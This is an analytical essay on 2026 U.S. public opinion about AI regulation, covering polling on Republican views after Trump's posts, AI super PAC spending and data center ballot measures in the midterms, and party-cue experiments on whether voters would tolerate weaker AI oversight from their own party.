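| Republicans' view of AI | Favorable | Unfavorable | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 55% | 38% | +17 |
| September 2026 | 47% | 48% | −1 |
| October 1–5, 2026 | 54% | 39% | +15 |

A net rating exaggerates changes, because a person who switches from unfavorable to favorable counts twice. It also has nearly twice the margin of error of an ordinary percentage. If each survey included about 375 Republicans, which would be typical for a national poll of 1,000 people, simple random sampling would give a margin of about 10 points on each net rating and about 14 points on the change between the two surveys. The 16-point rise is just above that. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which usually increases the margin,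 so the result is borderline.

Views also improved among other respondents. The net rating among all respondents rose by 10 points, from −9 to +1. If Republicans were 37% of the sample, the rating among everyone else must have risen by about 6 points, so it rose about 10 points more among Republicans. That difference is more relevant to judging Trump's influence than the Republican shift alone, and chance could easily produce it in samples of this size.

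Republicans' rating in the September survey might also have been unusually low. Their October rating was almost the same as their December one, so Trump may have reversed a temporary scare, or Navigator may have happened to reach a gloomier group of Republicans in September. If the September interviews took place after the 14th, they can't measure opinion before the posts.

Even if the improvement was real and Trump caused it, it would show that he had made Republicans like AI more, not that he had made them want less oversight. In the same October survey, 54% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 61% wanted more regulation, so at least 15% did both. Among people of any party who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more regulation. Perhaps Trump's reassurance changed how people answered the easiest question, whether they liked AI, and they kept their views on regulation because they could like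 AI and still want it regulated.

### Republicans who weren't sure about Trump's policy

In the anonymous *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. The gap was due to uncertainty rather than disapproval. On AI policy, 42% weren't sure and 18% disapproved, which is less than the 23% who disapproved of his performance overall. Among Republicans who had an opinion on his AI policy, 69% approved.

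Many Republicans also didn't know what Trump's policy was. Asked what he prioritized in AI, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first themselves and 58% didn't see Trump as putting innovation first, at least 31% were in both groups. These Republicans didn't see themselves as disagreeing with him, so they shouldn't be counted as having heard his cue and resisted it.

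Opinion could probably still change most among these uncertain Republicans. They like Trump and have no view of his AI policy, so many might adopt the "hoax" message if he repeated it for a year, but they might just as easily follow him toward "joint guardrails". Only 10% of Democrats weren't sure about his AI policy and 86% disapproved, so they already seemed to be answering as they would on any question about Trump.

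Polls of the whole public don't show a clear trend in approval of Trump's handling of AI. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on the day of the posts, found that 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March. The latest figures come from a November Reuters/Ipsos survey reported in EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last column excludes undecided people because some polls record far more of them than others.

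| Poll | Date | Approve | Disapprove | Approval among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll | Published September 14 | 23% | 57% | 29% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16 | 19% | 52% | 27% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 31% | 67% | 32% |
| Navigator Research | October 1–5 | 33% | 52% | 39% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | November | 26% | 56% | 32% |

The differences probably come mostly from the pollsters' methods. Some surveyed all adults and others only voters, and UMass asked whether Trump had handled AI well or poorly. Navigator's higher figure came from the survey that also found improved views of AI, so its sample may have been a little friendlier to both Trump and AI.

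### How much the lack of change means

The autumn polls are evidence against a sudden partisan split over AI regulation. If opinion had split as quickly as behavior did on Covid-19, a large new gap should have appeared by early October, and it didn't. But the polls can't rule out a slow split. On climate change, the partisan gap in Gallup's polls grew by only about 2.7 points a year between 1997 and 2008. At that rate, the gap would grow by less than a fifth of a point in three weeks, which is too little for these polls to detect.

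The polls could also miss a moderate effect. If 40% of Republicans heard about Trump's posts and one in ten of those changed their minds about regulation, Republican support would fall by 4 points. But two surveys with 375 Republicans each can't reliably detect a change of less than about 7 points, even before weighting. Most people could plausibly have missed the posts. In early October, 59% of Americans told Navigator that they had heard little or nothing about Trump's AI summit and the order renaming AI, although both were only days old.

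Another reason for caution is that Trump went from "hoax" to "joint guardrails" within about ten weeks. Polls taken in November would measure the effect of both messages, along with the lawmakers' dissent and the election campaign. Steady Republican opinion would be much better evidence of firm views if it had held against one consistent message from the whole party.

There was also no control group to show what Republicans would have thought in October if Trump had said nothing, and the news was full of reasons to become more worried. Interviewing Annenberg's panel a third time would remove much of the sampling noise, because it would follow the same people from before the posts to after them. It still couldn't separate Trump's influence from that of other events.

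In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to let the government test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) shows that about three-quarters supported the plan and 13% opposed it. Because all of them were told of Trump's involvement, the poll can't show how much his name affected their answers. To measure that, a pollster could describe the same plan to a new sample and tell a random third that Trump supports it, a third that he considers it unnecessary, and the rest nothing about him. Trump has given grounds for both descriptions, so the pollster wouldn't have to deceive anyone. If Republicans gave similar answers in all three groups, it would be reasonable to conclude that their support for testing doesn't depend on him.

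## AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Trump's "hoax" posts came seven weeks before the elections of November 3, 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. During the campaign, candidates from both parties turned against data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and AI companies' executives and investors spent heavily. Neither party became identified with AI as an issue, and it is hard to find a candidate who clearly won or lost because of a position on AI oversight.

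### Which party voters trusted

On September 15, the New York Times and Siena published a poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) notes that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports said Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI.

The Republican lead in the first poll was too small to mean much. A lead, like a net rating, is less certain than a single percentage. For a simple random sample of 1,503 likely voters, the number in the Times/Siena poll, the margin of error on the lead is:

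1.96 × √((0.42 + 0.40 − 0.02²) ÷ 1,503) ≈ 4.6 points

Republicans could therefore have been anywhere from about 7 points ahead to 3 points behind. The result also depends on the mix of ages in the sample. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. If another 5% of the sample had been under 30 instead of 45 to 64, the overall lead would have fallen by about 2.4 points, enough to erase it. Two pollsters who expect different turnout among young people could easily disagree about which party is ahead.

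The dates may also matter, since the Times and Siena almost certainly did most of their interviews before Trump's posts and Rasmussen did all of its afterward. Trump may have reduced trust in his party on AI, but two polls with different methods can't establish that. Rasmussen's usual lean can't explain the difference, because it tends to favor Republicans.

The polls may also differ because they handle voters who don't want to pick a party in different ways. Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) offered "both equally" as an answer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), people had to volunteer that they saw no difference. Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29% in late September. The Democratic share was close to that in the Times/Siena poll, but the Republican share was 13 points lower. In Quinnipiac's poll, 29% of voters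 named neither party, compared with 18% in the Times/Siena poll. Some voters with no view about AI may have picked Republicans in the Times/Siena poll, while similar voters picked neither party in Quinnipiac's.

Quinnipiac's 13-point Democratic lead on AI is also barely larger than the 12-point lead Democrats had when the same voters said which party they wanted to control the House. Many people were probably naming the party they already preferred, as Stubager and Slothuus found in Denmark. On health care, which Democrats have owned for decades, their lead was 24 points. In early October, Navigator Research found only a small Democratic advantage on AI, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. This fits Egan's argument that parties come to own an issue by passing laws and spending money on it, because neither party has done much of either on AI.

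### The rival super PACs

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of them that fought over AI. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

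Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with it, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Public First may help a Republican who supports safety testing, and Leading the Future may help a Democrat who opposes it. On climate change, by contrast, organized money was mostly helping one party by 2009. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, thinks AI industry leaders support both parties because they want to be seen accepting regulation while keeping it weak (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

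AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker. Most of it went to primaries. As of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI was becoming. That month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

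Some accounts of the AI industry's defeat combine its spending with the cryptocurrency industry's. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto super PACs (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*). The most expensive loss was in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. These results are therefore weak evidence about how voters treat candidates backed by AI money.

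### A New York primary and a South Carolina Senate race

The largest fight over AI was in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

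Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but the result doesn't suggest that voters rejected AI regulation, since they chose another candidate who supported it. Spending probably doesn't explain his loss either, because his allies outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. Other legislators might still hesitate to write an AI law after seeing the industry spend $8 million against someone who did, though they might equally notice the $15 million spent on his side. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

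In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate, the most the AI industry spent on any competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that usually elects Republicans.

The terrible year for Republicans probably hurt Graham more than her association with the industry did. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, in the closest races most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done noticeably better. For both groups, the party's bad year probably mattered more than which AI donors they had.

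### Forty-one votes on data centers

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers on November 3, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side opposing development won 40 of them: voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and seven were in Illinois.

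In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counts 47 measures, including four separate votes on rezoning land in Wilmington, Ohio. By this count, the restrictive side won 46, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

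Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning places voted much the same way. Alhambra, a Democratic-leaning city outside Los Angeles, voted 83% to lock in its ban. Rural Morgan County, Illinois, which usually votes Republican, voted 88% for restrictions. If, for example, 60% of those Morgan County voters were Republicans, at least 80% of those Republicans must have voted for restrictions, even if every vote against came from a Republican. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, also saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

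These places weren't a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), and people are most likely to organize one where a project already worries them. National polls better show how the parties differ, and they reveal a clear partisan gap alongside considerable Republican opposition.

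| Poll in 2026 | What respondents opposed | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July | A data center nearby | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Politico, July | A data center within 3 miles of home | 53% of Harris voters | 33% of Trump voters | 20 |
| Times/Siena, September | Building data centers to power AI | 75% | 47% | 28 |
| CBS News exit poll, November | A data center in their community | 87% | 62% | 25 |

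The Politico figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, the Times/Siena figures from Stan, and the exit poll figures from Lundry. The questions differ too much to establish a trend, but in all four polls the gap between the parties is larger than the 12-point gap on formal review of AI models.

Trump may be part of the reason. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes him as perhaps the only national politician to have praised data centers. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports a poll in which half of adults supported building more data centers when the question didn't mention Trump, including 61% of Trump voters and 49% of Harris voters. Support was lower when the question described a push by Trump to develop AI models, but that wording added both his name and AI, so either could have caused the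 drop.

### What people were voting against

Opposition to a data center is imperfect evidence of support for AI oversight. A person can dislike the building without having any opinion about the models inside it, and someone who wants strict testing of models might welcome a local data center for its tax revenue. A town's ban on data centers also doesn't affect whether developers test their models, and the company can often build somewhere else.

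Voters had many reasons to oppose data centers that were unrelated to AI. In a national survey by the polling company TrueDot in late October, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers. Harms from AI and strain on the power grid followed at 15% each, then water use at 13%. OpenAI paid for the survey, so its results call for some caution, but other polls also suggest that bills matter. Lundry cites one in which 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bills. Residents have also complained about noise and how much land the centers use.

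Electricity bills may affect support for data centers less than people's answers suggest. In polling described in Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), the best predictor of support was whether people thought a data center would make their community a better place to live. In focus groups held by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, people called the buildings "soulless", and some worried about surveillance, which is closer to a concern about AI itself.

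A desire for more control may connect the local votes to AI oversight. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who mentioned the facilities themselves. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, said in the Newsweek webinar covered by Mills that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. People who feel this way might well support AI safety tests, but a vote on a zoning rule doesn't show that they would.

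The local measures that most resembled oversight were the least popular. In Lundry's averages, the restrictive side won 79% in votes on specific projects and 78% on outright bans, but only 51% on rules about process, such as requiring public votes on large developments. Without Harwood, the average for process rules rises to 57%. There were only five such measures, and none mentioned data centers, so some voters may not have realized what they were for. Still, people who vote against a particular building won't necessarily support a procedure for reviewing all of them, or a procedure for testing AI models.

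### How much AI affected people's votes

Surveys gave wildly different answers about whether AI influenced the election, mostly because they asked different questions.

| Survey | What it measured | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, half the sample | Candidates' positions on data centers mattered "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
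| TrueDot, other half | Those positions influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| TrueDot | Data centers were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |

TrueDot's experiment is the most useful of these. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. The result was 24 points lower in the second group. People seem willing to say an issue had some influence when a pollster asks how much it mattered, so the 56% in NBC's exit poll is probably too high. In the same exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors.

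A question about the single most important issue can instead understate an issue's influence, because an issue can influence many people without being first for any of them. Reason argues that 3% was a lot for something that hardly anyone would have named in 2024, and that anger about data centers was part of a wider anger about prices. The magazine also acknowledges, against its own case, that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that the issue stopped distinguishing candidates once everyone had turned against data centers. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message.

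Individual candidates' results matched their party more closely than their position on data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had welcomed data centers but paused their construction before the election. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted to halt approvals. Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, also changed his position, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, but he won. In Ohio, Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points, although Husted had proposed a bill to protect people from higher electricity rates.

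Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). These positions evidently didn't stop them, but other factors helped them more. The AP Voter Poll found that most voters were exhausted with Trump (PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026)), and CBS News (2026) found that economic issues hurt Republicans.

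CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so this doesn't show that the issue changed many votes. Most Republicans opposed them too, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In September, 71% of voters told Quinnipiac that they preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, but telling a pollster this is much easier than voting for the other party's candidate because of their AI policy.

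### What the new Congress may do

Democrats will be able to investigate AI companies from January without any Republican votes. In *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, joked that tech executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas can compel companies to hand over documents and executives to testify, and unlike a new law they don't need the president's signature. Voters might welcome these investigations. When asked in Buchanan's polling which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

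It is less clear whether Democrats will focus on AI models or on data centers. James Talarico, a newly elected Democratic senator from Texas, campaigned to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. The exemption could cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Only the state legislature can end it, and doing so would not directly affect the safety of AI models.

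Seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump in September to seek a deal with China to slow AI development, and Bernie Sanders proposed a pause until the government can establish that AI is safe (Leubsdorf, *Trump's adamant AI stance*, 2026). These proposals would make AI oversight more prominent on the Democratic agenda, but they could also make Republicans more suspicious of it. Democrats would find Republican allies more easily in hearings on electricity costs, since many Republican voters also complain about them. Hearings on frontier models would be more relevant to oversight, and would divide the parties less if Republicans who take the risks seriously helped choose the witnesses.

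## Would voters accept weaker oversight from their own party?

In the November exit poll, most Republicans opposed a data center in their community, yet most of them still voted for Republican candidates. Nobody agrees with a candidate about everything, so voters of either party could also keep supporting a president who canceled an AI testing rule they valued. Much depends on how many of the people who say they want a safeguard would change their vote over it. The best evidence on this concerns democracy, a much older safeguard.

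### What voters give up for democratic principles

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how much Americans would give up for democratic principles. In late summer 2018, each of 1,691 respondents made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, whose party, policies and personal details varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate had also endorsed something undemocratic, such as prosecuting journalists or ignoring rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. This lowered the candidate's vote share by 11.7 points on average, but by only 3.5 points in match-ups that resembled real elections. Among people who would otherwise have backed their own party's candidate against the other party's, only 13.1% switched when their candidate took the undemocratic position. Respondents valued democracy, but most valued their party and its policies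 more. Ignorance doesn't explain their choices, because most had correctly identified such positions as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier.

Candidates would probably lose even fewer votes for weakening AI oversight than for taking undemocratic positions. Most Americans learn at school why courts and a free press matter, but hardly anyone learns why testing AI models matters. Voters also don't seem to punish politicians in proportion to the public harm. In the same experiment, candidates lost more votes for extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes than for undemocratic positions. People may find a personal scandal easier to judge than a change in the rules.

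### When a voter leaves

A simplified version of Graham and Svolik's model helps to show what partisan coding could change. Let *c* be the cost a voter assigns to the lost oversight. Let *a* be the candidate's other advantages in her eyes, from tax policy to plain party loyalty, measured in the same units. She leaves her party's candidate only if

c > a

Suppose *a* is 4. If *c* is 3, she regrets losing the oversight but stays, and if *c* is 5, she leaves. The rule applies only if the other candidate would keep the safeguard. If both would drop it, losing it gives her no reason to switch.

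Many voters in both parties start with a *c* above zero. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters of both parties said that companies should build the most powerful AI systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. Partisan coding can keep such a voter from leaving her party by raising *a*, because voting for the other party over AI starts to feel like joining it. It can also lower *c* by persuading her that nothing was lost.

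| Voter | a | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values oversight a little | 4 | 3 | Stays |
| Values oversight a lot | 4 | 5 | Leaves |
| Values oversight a lot, but coding has raised *a* | 6 | 5 | Stays |
| Used to value oversight a lot, but coding has lowered *c* | 4 | 1 | Stays |

The last two voters would vote the same way, but the one whose *a* has risen still knows she is giving something up. She may tell pollsters that she wants the rule back, or support a challenger in her party's primary. A voter whose *c* has fallen has little reason to do either. Trump's claim that AI needs only a strong president could lower *c*, because a voter who accepts that claim sees no loss when a testing rule disappears.

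Graham and Svolik also measured a double standard. They estimated that voters discounted a violation of democratic principles by 48.4% when their own party's candidate committed it. If the same discount applied to AI oversight, a voter who would count a loss as 5 against the other party would count it against her own as:

5 × (1 − 0.484) ≈ 2.6

With *a* at 4, she would stay. She would leave only if the loss were worth almost 8 to her before the discount.

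### How many voters have to leave

A politician can lose a close race if a small share of supporters defect. Suppose 100,000 people vote and a candidate is on course to win by 52,000 to 48,000. If 2,001 supporters switch to the opponent, the candidate loses by 50,001 to 49,999. In a district that splits 60–40, 10,001 would have to switch. If unhappy supporters stayed home instead, it would take about twice as many to change the result, because staying home takes a vote from one side without adding it to the other.

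| Expected split | Supporters who must switch | Share of supporters | Supporters who must stay home instead | Share of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 2,001 | 3.8% | 4,001 | 7.7% |
| 60–40 | 10,001 | 16.7% | 20,001 | 33.3% |

The 13.1% of supporters who switched in Graham and Svolik's experiment would easily defeat the candidate in the 52–48 race. They wouldn't be enough in the 60–40 district, though supporters from outside the party leave at higher rates and could make it close. The estimated loss in realistic match-ups is smaller, at 3.5 points. That would defeat only candidates who were on course for less than about 53.5% of the vote, and most House districts aren't that close in an ordinary year.

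In a safe district, voters can use their party's primary to punish a candidate without helping the other party, but Graham and Svolik found that they punish candidates only slightly more when the rival is from the same party. Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 13.3 points against a rival from their own party and 10.4 points against one from the other party. Strong partisans were also the most forgiving of their own side, and in most states the voters who would punish a candidate most severely can't vote in that party's primary.

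Still, these numbers mean that a small group of committed voters matters more than national polls suggest. If 4% of a candidate's supporters cared enough about testing AI models to abandon the candidate over it, they could decide a close race even if the rest never thought about the subject.

Sorting could remove this threat for presidents of both parties, even if voters became no more tolerant of weaker oversight. If the Republicans who cared most about AI oversight gradually became Democrats, a Republican president who weakened it would have fewer such supporters to lose. A Democratic president would have more of them, but they might stay even if the president weakened oversight, because the Republican Party would by then be known for opposing it.

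### Party-cue experiments on other issues

Experiments on welfare suggest that a party cue can lower *c* a lot. In the first study in *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003), 79 college students, nearly all strong partisans, read what looked like a newspaper report about a welfare proposal. One version of the proposal offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, job training and college tuition. The other offered $250 and few other benefits. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, and half read the reverse. The students then rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

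| Students | Average rating when their party supported the proposal | Average rating when their party opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservatives | 5.49 | 2.69 |

Once the students knew their party's position, the content of the policy had no detectable effect on whether they favored it. Liberals supported even the harsh program if Democrats did, and conservatives supported even the lavish one if Republicans did. Yet the students said that the details of the proposal had influenced them much more than party positions. In a later experiment in the paper, learning the party's position changed what students assumed the policy would do and which moral values they associated with it. A voter who judged an AI testing rule in the same way could sincerely say that she still cares about AI safety and that her party hasn't harmed it.

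The sample was small, and Cohen chose students with strong views. The reports also quoted politicians' reasons, so the students were responding to arguments as well as labels. Unexpectedly, students liked a proposal more when the party behind it seemed to be departing from its usual position, as when Republicans backed generous benefits. The effect was less certain when Democrats backed a harsh policy. If this result carries over to AI, a Democratic president who dropped a testing rule might meet less resistance than a Republican who did the same, since people expect Democrats to favor regulation.

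Barber and Pope (2019) ran a similar test with real statements in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*. They could do this because Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues during his first presidential campaign. Some respondents heard about a liberal position he had taken, others heard about a conservative one, and a control group answered without hearing about him. In an example from BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, respondents learned that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour before saying whether they did too. The people most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. This suggests that many of the same voters could have followed Trump when he called AI danger a hoax and again when he agreed to "joint guardrails".

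Voters can agree with a leader in a survey without giving anything up, so their agreement doesn't show what they would sacrifice. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a December 2025 Politico experiment that measured this in dollars. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes, or $780 a year, for a bill Trump endorsed. Few voters seem likely to value an AI testing rule that highly. But the endorsement may also have convinced some people that the bill was better, in which case they weren't knowingly paying more out of loyalty.

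There is also some real-world evidence from Finland, where voters, as elsewhere, typically favor welfare programs but often barely punish parties that cut them. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two reforms there and found that voters' policy preferences shifted in response to reforms that their preferred parties had started. Finland has several sizable parties, so unhappy voters can usually find another one with similar views. Switching parties should therefore be easier there than in the United States, where the only realistic alternative is usually the party a voter likes least.

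Other experiments have found clear limits to party cues. Researchers writing for LSE compared a preschool policy, whose ideology was unclear, with a change in unemployment benefits. Both Democrats and Republicans could tell that cutting the benefits was the conservative position, and party cues influenced them less on that policy than on preschool. More information about a policy's consequences also narrowed the range of positions a party could take without losing its followers' support. Encouraging people to think harder did not measurably weaken party cues in Tappin and McKay's study, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026).

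Party cues may even make some people look for information about a policy. In *Uncertain Signals*, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on an invented trade agreement. Negative cues reduced support for the agreement but also prompted people to find out more about it.

Testing frontier models is more like the preschool policy than like unemployment benefits, because it isn't obviously left-wing or right-wing. A clear explanation of what a test does would make voters rely somewhat less on party cues, though in a real dispute each party would give its own explanation.

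### Experiments on AI

Toscano and Stone (2026) report the closest experiment on AI policy in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. Each respondent considered a candidate whose party (Democratic or Republican) and position on AI were randomly assigned. The candidate favored making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for the power that data centers need. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

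Voters of both parties favored candidates who supported liability. Republican candidates who supported preemption lost a lot of support in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, even among voters on their own side, but lost none in other states. Trump had been calling for a single federal standard, so many voters in those 17 states were objecting to a position he held, though the question didn't mention him.

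This is some evidence against own-side tolerance, but Toscano and Stone advise caution about people's reports of changing their vote. Respondents also didn't have to choose between two candidates. A voter who goes from certain to fairly sure about a Republican candidate is "less likely" to vote for him but will probably still do so. In terms of the rule, the experiment measures something like *c* without comparing it with *a*. The penalty also appeared in the states where Republican candidates usually have the most votes to spare, so its main effect might be in primaries.

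*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) tested whether voters punish a party for misusing AI. In June 2024, some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents were told that candidates from one party had used AI to deceive voters, for example with fake content. Democrats and Republicans recognized that their own party had violated a norm, but they rated it no less favorably than people who hadn't been told about the deception. Democrats also became more supportive of halting AI development, whichever party was responsible, so their own party's misuse of AI could evidently make them want stricter rules without making them like the party less.

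The party's own supporters didn't lower their ratings, but neither did independents or supporters of the other party, so party loyalty alone can't explain the result. People may have already expected politicians to behave this way, or a short description may not have been enough to change their opinion of a party they had known for years.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports how people in the United States, Germany and Italy responded to invented political statements about AI that carried no party label. A pessimistic statement about AI and jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement had more effect on people who began with the opposite view of the technology, so the statements brought the two groups closer together. A party label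 could prevent this by giving people a reason to dismiss an argument they would otherwise have learned from.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the message and the messenger presented to 2,142 Americans. The message affected support for regulating AI, but the messenger made little difference. None of the messengers was partisan, so the result may only show that people don't care much which nonpartisan source they hear from.

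Wang (2026) registered a trial in August, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, that won't settle the question either. It asks some participants to reflect on an economic or cultural group they belong to before they answer questions about AI, but it doesn't use party labels. None of these experiments told voters that their own party had weakened a rule for AI models and then asked them to choose between candidates.

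### Tolerance without coding

Voters may tolerate weaker oversight from their own party even if the issue never becomes partisan. Few voters consider AI a top priority, and if *c* is already low, partisanship doesn't need to lower it. Many Republicans who approved of Trump in September had no opinion of his AI policy, so they could support him without giving up anything they knew they valued.

People's actions also suggest that *c* is lower than their answers imply. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% of the sample signed when given a link. Voting against one's party over AI is a bigger step than signing a petition, so Quinnipiac's finding that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails probably also overstates how many would vote that way.

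This objection is right about most voters today. Partisan coding would matter more for the few who already care enough to leave their party, and for those who might start to care. An accident or a few years of worrying news can make an indifferent voter concerned, but a voter who sees AI safety as the other party's cause has a reason to doubt the news.

### Whether both parties' voters would do it

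This evidence does not suggest that only Republicans would excuse their own side. In Graham and Svolik's contests between the parties, Republican candidates lost 10.9 points for taking an undemocratic position and Democratic candidates lost 9.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* notes that Barber and Pope also found that Democrats followed a cue from Barack Obama, although the evidence for Trump's influence was stronger.

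*Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion daily, found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, a month after winning the presidency and both houses of Congress. It suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the government. This is only a correlation, and other events that winter could explain it, but the timing fits Pew's finding that the two parties switched places on whether they trust the government to regulate AI. If the pattern holds, Democrats could become more relaxed about AI under a Democratic president, just when that president could loosen the rules.

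Democratic officials, including Governors Hochul of New York and Polis of Colorado, have already weakened some AI rules. These cases reveal little about Democratic voters, because most of them probably never heard about the changes. But they show that Democratic officials can face the same pressure from industry or Washington as Republicans.

### Whether visible harm would change votes

A disaster might override party loyalty. If an AI system shut down a hospital network, voters wouldn't need a party leader to tell them that something had gone wrong. But Covid-19 is a discouraging precedent, because the partisan gap persisted as people saw more of the disease. An election in Montana is another.

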